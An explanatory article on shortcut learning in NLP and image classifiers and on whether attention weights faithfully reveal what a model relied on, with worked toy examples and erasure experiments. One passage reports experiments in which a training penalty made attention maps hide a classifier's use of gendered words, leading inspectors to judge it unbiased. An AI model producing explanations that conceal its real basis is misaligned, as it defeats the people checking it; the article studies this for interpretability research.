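# Shortcut learning and the faithfulness of attention-based explanations

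## Shortcuts, attention weights and faithful explanations

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the program's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in those examples but is not what the network is meant to use. A network that has learned a shortcut can score very well until it is run on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. People who want to know what a network relied on often look at its attention weights, the numbers by which some networks multiply each part of the input before adding the parts together. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether those weights show what drove a prediction.

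### Why networks learn shortcuts

The usual image example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which recognition systems labelled cows correctly on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, treat this as one case of a general pattern. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, and they call the cue the rule relies on (here, grass) a shortcut feature. In looser usage, "shortcut" can also mean the cue.

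In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. But the word check would wrongly give the same answer if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

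One reason training could favour the cruder method is that few training examples contradict it. In MNLI, a large and widely used training set for this task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in which word overlap gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could get them right with a second crude rule about the word "not".

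The other part is the loss, the number that training is designed to lower. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Each example pushes on the score of the correct label with strength $1-p$. If word overlap alone brings $p$ to 0.99, that strength is only 0.01, so the example does little to make the network learn grammar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe cross-entropy as encouraging networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

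Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed the effect in a controlled study of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained image classifiers on scans from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of scans were positive for pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new scans from those systems and 0.815 on scans from a third, in Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone, without using the images, reached 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans, helped by cues such as a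 metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how well the hospital predicted the disease. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the model scored 0.739 on scans from those two systems and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Strengthening the shortcut therefore raised the score on the hospital systems used for training and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the experiment still identifies the cause much better than a simple comparison of hospitals.

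### Why ordinary tests miss them

Developers normally split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This measures in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on test data drawn the same way as the training data. Because the split is random, the shortcut appears in the test set too. Unlike an overfitted model, which memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, a model that relies on a shortcut succeeds on new examples as long as they come from the same source.

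Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these data: one uses shape, one counts white pixels (the moons are smaller), and one uses location. No in-distribution test can show which rule the network learned, and nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the intended one. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects, they found that the network had learned location.

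Moving the objects measures out-of-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on data drawn differently from the training data. In this field, that usually means data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A challenge set is a test set built so that a model relying on a given shortcut gets it wrong. McCoy and colleagues built one for word overlap and two related rules, and used it to test BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the challenge sentences where the rules give the wrong answer, it scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the rule, while guessing would have scored 50%. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT's best result on a two-way choice between arguments fell from 77% to 53% after they balanced cue words such as "not" across the two answers.

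Language models larger and newer than BERT also use shortcuts, though the recent evidence here is second-hand. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists reliance on artefacts in the data as an important challenge for large language models. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues that found such models using word overlap, negation, position and style as shortcuts. Neither passage quantifies how much accuracy depends on the shortcuts.

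### How an attention layer works

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier translation networks had to compress a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers). Their network kept a vector for each source word and computed a new weighted sum of those vectors for each word of the translation.

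The general form, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, set out, has three steps. Suppose the input has $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The layer first computes a score for each token, then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and then adds up the tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i$$

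The query $q$ is a vector that represents what the layer is looking up, and the key $k_i$ is the vector for token $i$ that the layer compares with the query. Each key has $m$ entries. The comparison gives the score $s_i$, which is used to compute the attention weight $\alpha_i$. The value $v_i$ is the vector that token $i$ adds to the weighted sum, and the output $c$ is that sum, which goes on to the rest of the network. The 2014 version computed the scores with a small neural network instead of a product of vectors, but the other two steps are the same. The parameters for all these steps are trained together with the rest of the network, on the same loss.

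Softmax makes every attention weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1, so each weight is a share of a fixed total. One token's weight can rise only if another's falls, and the weights must still add up to 1 even when no token in the input matters much.

The attention weights depend on the query and the keys. The values enter only in the last step, so the weights alone can mislead a reader. For example, a toy classifier for film reviews might have three input tokens, each with a single number as its value, and a positive output that means "positive review".

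| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "Gazette" | 1.10 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| "slow" | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The exponentials of the scores are 6, 3 and 1. Softmax divides them by their total of 10, giving attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output is 0.06 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.56, so the classifier predicts "positive". "Superb" has twice the attention weight of "Gazette" but contributes only a tenth as much to the output. Suppose the *Gazette* is a newspaper whose reviews in the training data were mostly favourable. Its name is then a shortcut, much like the metal token on the X-rays, and the prediction depends almost entirely on it.

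In one respect, attention is easier to interpret in the toy model than in a real network: nothing follows the sum, so each token's contribution is a definite number. In a real network, later layers transform $c$, and the effect of one token can depend on the others. The network may also have mixed the tokens before attention reaches them. Bibal and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, the vector for each word already contains information about its neighbours. A weight on "superb" is then partly a weight on the words around it.

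### Faithful and plausible explanations

Serrano (2024) observes in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* that attention layers explicitly weight the representations of their inputs, so researchers often assumed that the weights identify what the model found important. Her own experiments led her to describe attention as a noisy indicator of importance. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention this way. Its system predicts which laws apply to a court case and offers its attention over sentences as the explanation. The paper recounts the 2019 dispute in which Jain and Wallace denied that attention explains predictions and Wiegreffe and Pinter answered them in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). It supports its own use of the weights by erasure, which means removing the most attended sentences and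 checking whether the prediction changes.

Much of the argument depends on what "explanation" means. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model used to reach its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. For example, a heat map that highlighted the metal token on an X-ray would look medically absurd, but it could accurately show what the classifier used.

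Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement can measure only an explanation's plausibility. If people understood the model well enough to check the explanation, they argue, they would not need it. Suppose the toy classifier keeps its attention weights but its values change to 1, 0.2 and −1. The contributions become 0.6, 0.06 and −0.1, and the output is still 0.56. The input, weights and output are the same as before, but "superb" now drives the prediction instead of "Gazette". A person judging the attention weights has to give them the same rating for both classifiers, although they are misleading about the first and roughly right about the second. Asking more people, or experts, would not help, because the weights do not contain the information that distinguishes the two classifiers.

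Measuring how useful an explanation is to people does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that claims of inherent interpretability need the same testing as any other claim, including for attention, which looks inherently interpretable because its weights are part of the computation.

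Plausibility still matters. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue that a correct explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

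### Two questions and four answers

Using attention to look for shortcuts raises two questions that need separate evidence: whether the model uses the shortcut, and whether attention shows it. The first is about the model's behaviour across a whole dataset, and a challenge set can largely answer it without any explanation of the model's predictions. Answering the second requires some independent knowledge of what the model used, so that the explanation can be checked against it.

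A few heat maps are poor evidence on the first question, even when each map is accurate. Zhou and colleagues studied a sentiment classifier in which the word "memorable" had an importance score of 0.48, computed by a method other than attention. They tested the natural generalisation that more strongly positive words score at least as high, and found that it held for 3.1% of those words.

Putting the two answers together gives four cases.

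| | High attention weight on the shortcut | Low attention weight on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the shortcut | Visible shortcut | Hidden shortcut |
| Model does not use it | False alarm | Correct all-clear |

Developers can fix a visible shortcut, for instance by debiasing, which means changing the data or the training so that the model stops using it. A false alarm leads them to waste effort, and perhaps lose some accuracy, fixing a fault that does not exist. A correct all-clear looks the same on the attention map as a hidden shortcut.

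That resemblance makes the hidden shortcut dangerous. In-distribution accuracy is high because the shortcut works on the test set, and the attention map looks plausible because the weight is on words like "superb". A developer who might have kept testing a model with no explanation now has a reason to stop. The model fails later, in a new hospital or with a new newspaper, and the failure affects people who had no part in the testing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation for it. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may rely on a forecast that they would have rejected had they known its real basis.

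Researchers have deliberately trained models whose attention maps hide a shortcut. Bibal and colleagues describe 2020 experiments by Pruthi and others with classifiers that relied on gendered words such as pronouns. A penalty added during training pushed attention away from those words. The classifiers kept using them, but the attention maps no longer highlighted them, and people who looked at the maps concluded that the models were unbiased. Because the penalty was designed to produce this result, the experiments show that attention maps can hide a shortcut, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

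## Finding a shortcut and showing that a model uses it

To test whether attention reveals a shortcut, researchers must first show that a model uses one. They look for a feature that predicts the label in the training data, then check whether the model's predictions depend on it. Much of the work on both steps uses natural language inference.

### The task and its datasets

Each example in this task has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. SNLI, a dataset from 2015, has about 550,000 training examples. Its creators showed crowd workers captions of Flickr photographs and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces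 the example in the workers' instructions, which has the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

MNLI, the successor to SNLI, has about 390,000 training examples. Its premises come from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources, but crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way as for SNLI. The three labels are about equally common in both datasets, so guessing is right about a third of the time.

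The workers' habits left clues to the labels. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors", which echo the instructions, are among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI. "Sleeping" is a sign of contradiction because it contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" is another, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

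### Counting labels

The simplest way to find such clues is to count how often each word occurs with each label. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) report that "nobody" occurs in 2,368 SNLI training examples labeled "contradiction" and 13 with another label, so 99.5% of the examples containing the word are labeled "contradiction".

A high share alone is weak evidence, because a word that occurs three times and always in contradictions has a share of 100%. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, therefore rank words by a z-score, which also takes account of how often the word occurs:

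$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of the word's occurrences that have a given label, $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word and the label were unrelated (one third in SNLI), and $n$ is the number of occurrences. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. For "nobody", the numerator is 0.995 − 0.333 = 0.661 before rounding and the denominator is 0.0097, so $z$ is about 68. The word that occurs three times gets 2.4. (Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it occurs twice in an example, while the figures for "nobody" count examples, so their own score for it would differ a little.)

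SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and some of them will look skewed by chance. Gardner and colleagues correct for this with a strict threshold, a $z$ of about 5. A very large number of words still exceed it, including some that nobody would notice by eye. The two words with the highest scores for "neutral" are "for" and "to". Common words can score highly even when the skew is slight. For example, a word with 100,000 occurrences, 40% of them neutral, would have a $z$ of about 45.

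Word counts miss clues that involve several words or no particular word. A partial-input classifier, which is an ordinary classifier given only part of each example, can find these clues. Here, that part is the hypothesis. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier without the premise should do little better than guess. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple one, based on counts of words and word pairs, and it scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%.

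In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% on SNLI with a recurrent network that saw only the hypothesis. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On the other four it did no better, which shows only that this classifier found no useful clues in the hypotheses. They also point out that some success without the premise could legitimately come from knowledge of the world. For example, a person could reject the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", from one of their datasets, without reading the premise. But it is hard to explain 69% on SNLI's photo captions that way, because so many of the clues trace back to the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses.

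Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that BERT, trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone, scored 88% on examples written by GPT-4, against 72% on SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain many of the same clues as the crowd workers', in a stronger form.

### When a predictive word counts as a shortcut

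A large z-score shows that a word predicts the label, but researchers disagree about whether a model should ignore such a word. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that no single word should carry information about the label in any task that requires understanding language, because context can reverse the meaning of any word. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. If the word predicts the label, they say, that reflects how people happened to write the reviews.

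They model this with a writer who starts from balanced examples and throws some away. Suppose every review is either positive or negative, and the writer discards a negative review containing "amazing" with probability $r$ and thinks of another. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive is then $1/(2-r)$, which is one half if $r=0$ and two thirds if $r=0.5$. With $r=0.5$, collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share at two thirds, but the z-score grows with the square root of $n$. Any bias in how people write will therefore become statistically detectable in a large enough dataset.

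Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations as equivalent. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive label if the reviewers like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the label, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to disappear with different reviewers. He also shows that real text could rarely meet the strict standard. In his toy grammar, every review consists of a subject, a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. The verb and the adjective both stop predicting the label only if exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use negation. People don't use negation that evenly, and the imbalance is not a bias. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation takes knowledge of the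 task as well as statistics.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, make the opposite objection, that balancing single words across labels does not go far enough. In their example of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every z-score is zero. But a model could still memorise the word pairs, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn from in these four reviews.

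Eisenstein's objection seems right for sentiment, where "amazing" is evidence, but it matters less for natural language inference. Knowing that "nobody" occurs somewhere in a pair of sentences should not tell anyone how the two are related. Serrano and colleagues chose the task for their experiments because this is relatively uncontroversial. It is still a judgement about the task, as Eisenstein says it has to be, and it did not come from the z-score.

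### Testing whether the model uses it

None of this shows that a model uses the word. "Nobody" occurs in only 0.4% of SNLI's training examples, and a model that had learned to compare the two sentences could get those right without treating the word as a signal.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, had learned to associate individual words with labels when trained on SNLI. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model one word at a time with nothing else in either sentence. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by an average of 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. It had evidently learned the associations. But a one-word input is very different from a real example, and Gardner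 and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

Serrano and colleagues designed a test that uses real sentences. They take the test examples that contain a given word and split them into those with the word's usual label and those with any other label. For "nobody", the usual label is contradiction. A model that relies on the word should be more accurate on the first group than on the second. Overall accuracy on examples with "nobody" would not reveal this reliance, because nearly all of them are contradictions, so the shortcut raises the score.

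The null hypothesis is that the model is equally accurate on both groups, so that its errors are scattered at random between them. The test, called a permutation test, considers every way of shuffling the right and wrong answers among the examples while keeping the group sizes and the total number of right answers fixed. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the usual-label group has at least as many right answers as the model really got there. For a single word there is an exact formula. If $U$ examples have the usual label, $N$ have another label, and the model gets $c$ right in total, $u$ of them in the usual-label group, then

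$$p = \sum_{k \ge u} \frac{\binom{U}{k}\binom{N}{c-k}}{\binom{U+N}{c}}$$

Suppose that the model gets 85 of the 90 test examples with the usual label right, and 5 of the 10 without it. If the ten errors were scattered at random, about one would fall in the smaller group, but five did (p-value about 0.0007).

One word seldom gives enough examples, and testing each word separately would produce some false positives. Serrano and colleagues therefore pool the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". For SNLI, this gives roughly 150 words, which they use in a single test. An example goes into the usual-label group if its label is the usual one for any listed word it contains, and into the other group if its label is unusual for any of them. A contradiction that contains both "nobody" and "outdoors" goes into both groups. Such examples raise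 or lower both groups' accuracies together, so they probably make a real difference harder to detect.

For three copies of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, trained on SNLI, the p-values were all below $10^{-22}$, too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. To judge how heavily a model relies on the shortcut, a reader needs the two accuracies rather than the p-value, which depends on the number of examples as well as on the gap in accuracy. With ten times as many examples in the same proportions, the model in the invented case would still score 94% on one group and 50% on the other, but its p-value would be many orders of magnitude smaller.

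The p-value also does not explain the gap. Serrano and colleagues note that examples with unusual labels may sometimes be lower quality because of how the crowd workers produced them. A model could do worse on those examples for reasons unrelated to the word. Because the test pools its words, it cannot show that "nobody" or any other particular word is responsible.

### Building a challenge set

The permutation test is limited to the examples in the ordinary test set, few of which have unusual labels. A challenge set supplies more of them. The easiest way to make one is to filter an existing test set. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier on the test sets of SNLI and MNLI and kept the examples it got wrong, which they called "hard". The MNLI version is known as MNLI-hard. The best of three models published between 2016 and 2018 scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples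 and 72.7% on the hard ones. Part of that drop may come from examples that are mislabelled or are difficult for other reasons. Filtering can also create a new clue. For example, if it removes the contradictions that contain "no", the word will then mostly signal the other two labels.

Writing new examples gives more control. McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate HANS, their test set for word overlap and two related rules. One example has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". Each rule has five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template, or 30,000 in all. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI's training set, so that a model could not fail simply because the verb was unfamiliar.

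The pattern of BERT's errors on HANS makes it unlikely that the model scored low only because the task was too hard, as can happen on a challenge set. A model that could not do the task would score about 50% on both halves, but BERT was almost always right where the rules work and far below 50% where they fail. On sentences that swap subject and object, like the example with the doctors and the lawyer, it scored 0%. McCoy and colleagues cite other work where the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information and did not use it.

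Fever-Symmetric tests fact verification, in which a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. It pairs each claim with evidence on both sides, so the claim's wording alone doesn't reveal the answer. For example, the claim "The bridge opened in 1932" might appear once with a sentence giving that year and once with a sentence giving 1935. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, using pairs that share nearly all their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

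*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports BERT-base's scores on all four sets and uses the model as the starting point for a debiasing method.

| Training data | Ordinary test (%) | Challenge set | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | MNLI-hard | 77.0 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | HANS | 62.4 |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 85.6 | Fever-Symmetric, versions 1 and 2 | 55.1 and 63.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 91.0 | PAWS | 33.5 |

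BERT-base's overall score of 62.4% on HANS is less impressive than it looks. The score covers both halves of the set, so a model that always followed the rules would get 50%. If BERT-base got nearly everything right in the half where the rules work, as McCoy and colleagues found, it got only about 25% right in the other half. On PAWS it scored below chance, as one would expect of a model that treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

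Challenge sets can mislead too. Serrano warns in her dissertation that they very likely contain undetected biases of their own, because the features of natural text are so entangled. For example, a model could score well on HANS by picking up on some regularity in its templates. This risk is a reason to use several sets built in different ways.

Li and colleagues published in 2025 but tested BERT-base, a 2018 model whose scores are a poor guide to current language models. They trained it on MNLI, FEVER or QQP before testing it, so it could learn the habits of the people who wrote those datasets. A current model that answers from a prompt may have had no such training, although the datasets are public and its training data may include them. The same tests would still work on such a model. For instance, deleting the premise from the prompt would show how often the model gives the right label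 without the text needed to determine it.

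## Testing attention by removing what it weights

A challenge set can show that a model uses a shortcut, but not whether the model's attention weights would have revealed it. Erasure tests the weights directly. If attention weights measure importance, removing the item with the largest weight should change the model's output more than removing any other item.

### Setting a weight to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested text classifiers they had trained. They ran a classifier on a text, set one attention weight to zero, and renormalised the others, dividing them by their new total so that they again added up to 1. Then they reran the part of the network that comes after attention.

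They compared the class probabilities before and after in two ways. One was to check for a decision flip, meaning that a different class now had the highest probability. The other was the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y p_y\ln\frac{p_y}{m_y}+\tfrac12\sum_y q_y\ln\frac{q_y}{m_y},\qquad m_y=\frac{p_y+q_y}{2}$$

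Here $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$ before the erasure and $q_y$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

Serrano and Smith renormalise the remaining attention weights because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero. Such shrunken sums never occur in training, so the classifier's output on them might be a poor guide to how it normally works.

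Serrano and Smith erase at the attention layer, instead of deleting words from the text, to separate attention from the encoder. The encoder is the earlier part of the network that produces the vectors attention adds up, and deleting a word could change the vectors it produces for the surrounding words. Erasing at the attention layer also makes the test lenient, because the weights only have to rank the vectors that reach that layer, however thoroughly the encoder has already mixed the words together. They describe this as the lowest standard anyone could expect attention to meet.

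The toy film-review classifier illustrates the procedure. Its attention weights were 0.6 for "superb", 0.3 for "Gazette" and 0.1 for "slow", the corresponding values were 0.1, 2 and −1, and the output of 0.56 meant "positive". In the table, the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-c})$, converts each output $c$ into a probability.

| Token erased | Remaining weights | Output | Probability of "positive" | JS divergence | Flip? |
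|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | | |
| "superb" | "Gazette" 0.75, "slow" 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.012 | No |
| "Gazette" | "superb" 0.86, "slow" 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.012 | Yes |
| "slow" | "superb" 0.67, "Gazette" 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.001 | No |

Without "superb", the output is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, so the classifier becomes more confident. Without "Gazette", the output drops just below zero and the decision flips. The two JS divergences are almost equal (0.0121 and 0.0116) because the probability rises about as much in the first case as it falls in the second. Attention ranks the three tokens correctly by JS divergence, but only the flip shows that the positive decision depended on the newspaper's name.

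### One item at a time

Serrano and Smith trained models on four datasets, to sort Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating. For each dataset, they used hierarchical networks, with one attention layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences, and flat networks, with a single attention layer over all the words. Each design had a recurrent encoder that read the whole sequence in both directions, a convolutional encoder that mixed each item only with its close neighbours, or no encoder, which made 24 models, 16 of them with encoders. They tested only the final attention layer, so in a hierarchical network the erased item is a sentence.

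For each text, they erased the item with the highest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. Serrano gives the results for the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, as percentages of the test texts:

| Dataset | Only the top item flips the decision | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
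| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

These figures support attention as a guide to importance. On IMDB, the top item alone flips the decision nearly nine times as often as the random item alone, though on Amazon the ratio is below three. Measured by JS divergence, removing the top item nearly always changed the output more than removing the random one, and in most of the exceptions the two items had similar weights.

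However, most decisions did not flip either way. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these networks usually spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. They think redundancy is part of the reason. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so removing any one of them doesn't change the decision, even if the model was using it. The absence of a flip is therefore weak evidence against attention. Stronger evidence is that removing the top item often changed the output barely more than removing the other, even when the top item's weight was 0.4 higher.

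### Removing items until the decision flips

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision flipped. If the ranking is good, this should take few removals. Ideally they would have compared the number of removals with the size of the smallest set whose removal flips the decision, but finding that set means trying every combination. A review of 16 sentences has 65,536 combinations, and the search is infeasible for a flat network attending to hundreds of words.

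They compared attention with three other rankings instead. One was random. Another used the gradient, which is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises as a given weight increases. The last multiplied the gradient by the attention weight. If any of these reaches a flip with fewer removals, the attention ranking has not found the smallest set. (Beating all three would not show that it had.)

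In the toy classifier, each token's gradient is proportional to its value, so the gradient ranking puts "Gazette" first, and removing that one token flips the decision. The attention ranking puts "superb" first, and it takes two removals to flip the decision.

Attention usually did better than the random order. But in ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller flipping set than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking found the smaller set for at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better still. These counts exclude texts whose decision never flipped.

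Serrano tested whether the rankings differed only among weights too small to matter to someone reading a heat map. The differences remained when Serrano measured how much of the total attention weight had been removed under each ranking by the time the decision flipped. In many cases, removing items in gradient order skipped a considerable share of the attention weight, took out an item with a much lower weight, and still flipped the decision sooner.

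The gradient has an advantage here because it measures how the output responds to the weights, which is close to what the test measures. The result is therefore good evidence that better rankings than attention exist, but much weaker evidence that gradients are the right explanation. Serrano and Smith don't treat gradients as a gold standard either. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compares attention with gradients directly. Even so, attention is a problem for someone looking for a shortcut, because the items it highlights are often not the smallest group that the decision depends on.

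In many models, especially the flat recurrent ones, a large fraction of the items had to be removed before the model's decision changed, no matter which ranking set the order of removal. Even a faithful explanation is hard to use if it consists of hundreds of words.

### What the encoder does to the weights

The flat networks with convolutional encoders changed their decisions after far fewer removals than those with recurrent encoders, and networks with no encoder changed theirs after the fewest. Without an encoder, ranking items by attention also worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better.

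The likely reason is that recurrent encoders mix the words together before attention reaches them. A flat network has no such encoder, so each vector that reaches its attention layer represents a single word, and setting that vector's weight to zero removes everything the word contributed. With a recurrent encoder, the other 99 vectors in a 100-word review may also carry information about the word "superb", and that information remains when the word's own vector is erased. Serrano and Smith cite a related effect in machine translation, where recurrent encoders shift information so that attention lands one word away from where a person would expect.

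This fits the results well, but random removal also flipped decisions faster in the models without encoders, which suggests that their decisions were easier to upset in general. Leaving out the encoder also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points compared with the recurrent models, depending on the dataset and design.

All this evidence comes from classifiers built in 2019, with a single set of weights in the final attention layer. Serrano and Smith warn that other forms of attention, including the kind in transformers, may behave differently. They also point out that decision flips would be too crude a measure for a model that generates text, because it chooses among so many words that almost any change could alter its choice.

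### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Other researchers use erasure to score explanations of any kind, with or without attention. DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two best-known scores in 2020, as part of a benchmark called ERASER. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set them out and compare them. Both scores apply to a rationale $R$, which is the set of words that an explanation picks out as important, such as the five with the highest attention weights:

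$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class given the full text, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without the rationale, and $x^{R}$ is the rationale alone. A high comprehensiveness score means that the prediction depended on the rationale. Lower is better for sufficiency, and a score near or below zero means that the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction.

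The toy classifier has no encoder, so deleting a word has the same effect as setting its weight to zero and renormalising. As a rationale, "superb" has a comprehensiveness of −0.14 and a sufficiency of 0.11. "Gazette" has a comprehensiveness of 0.15 and a sufficiency of −0.24, so it is the better rationale by both measures.

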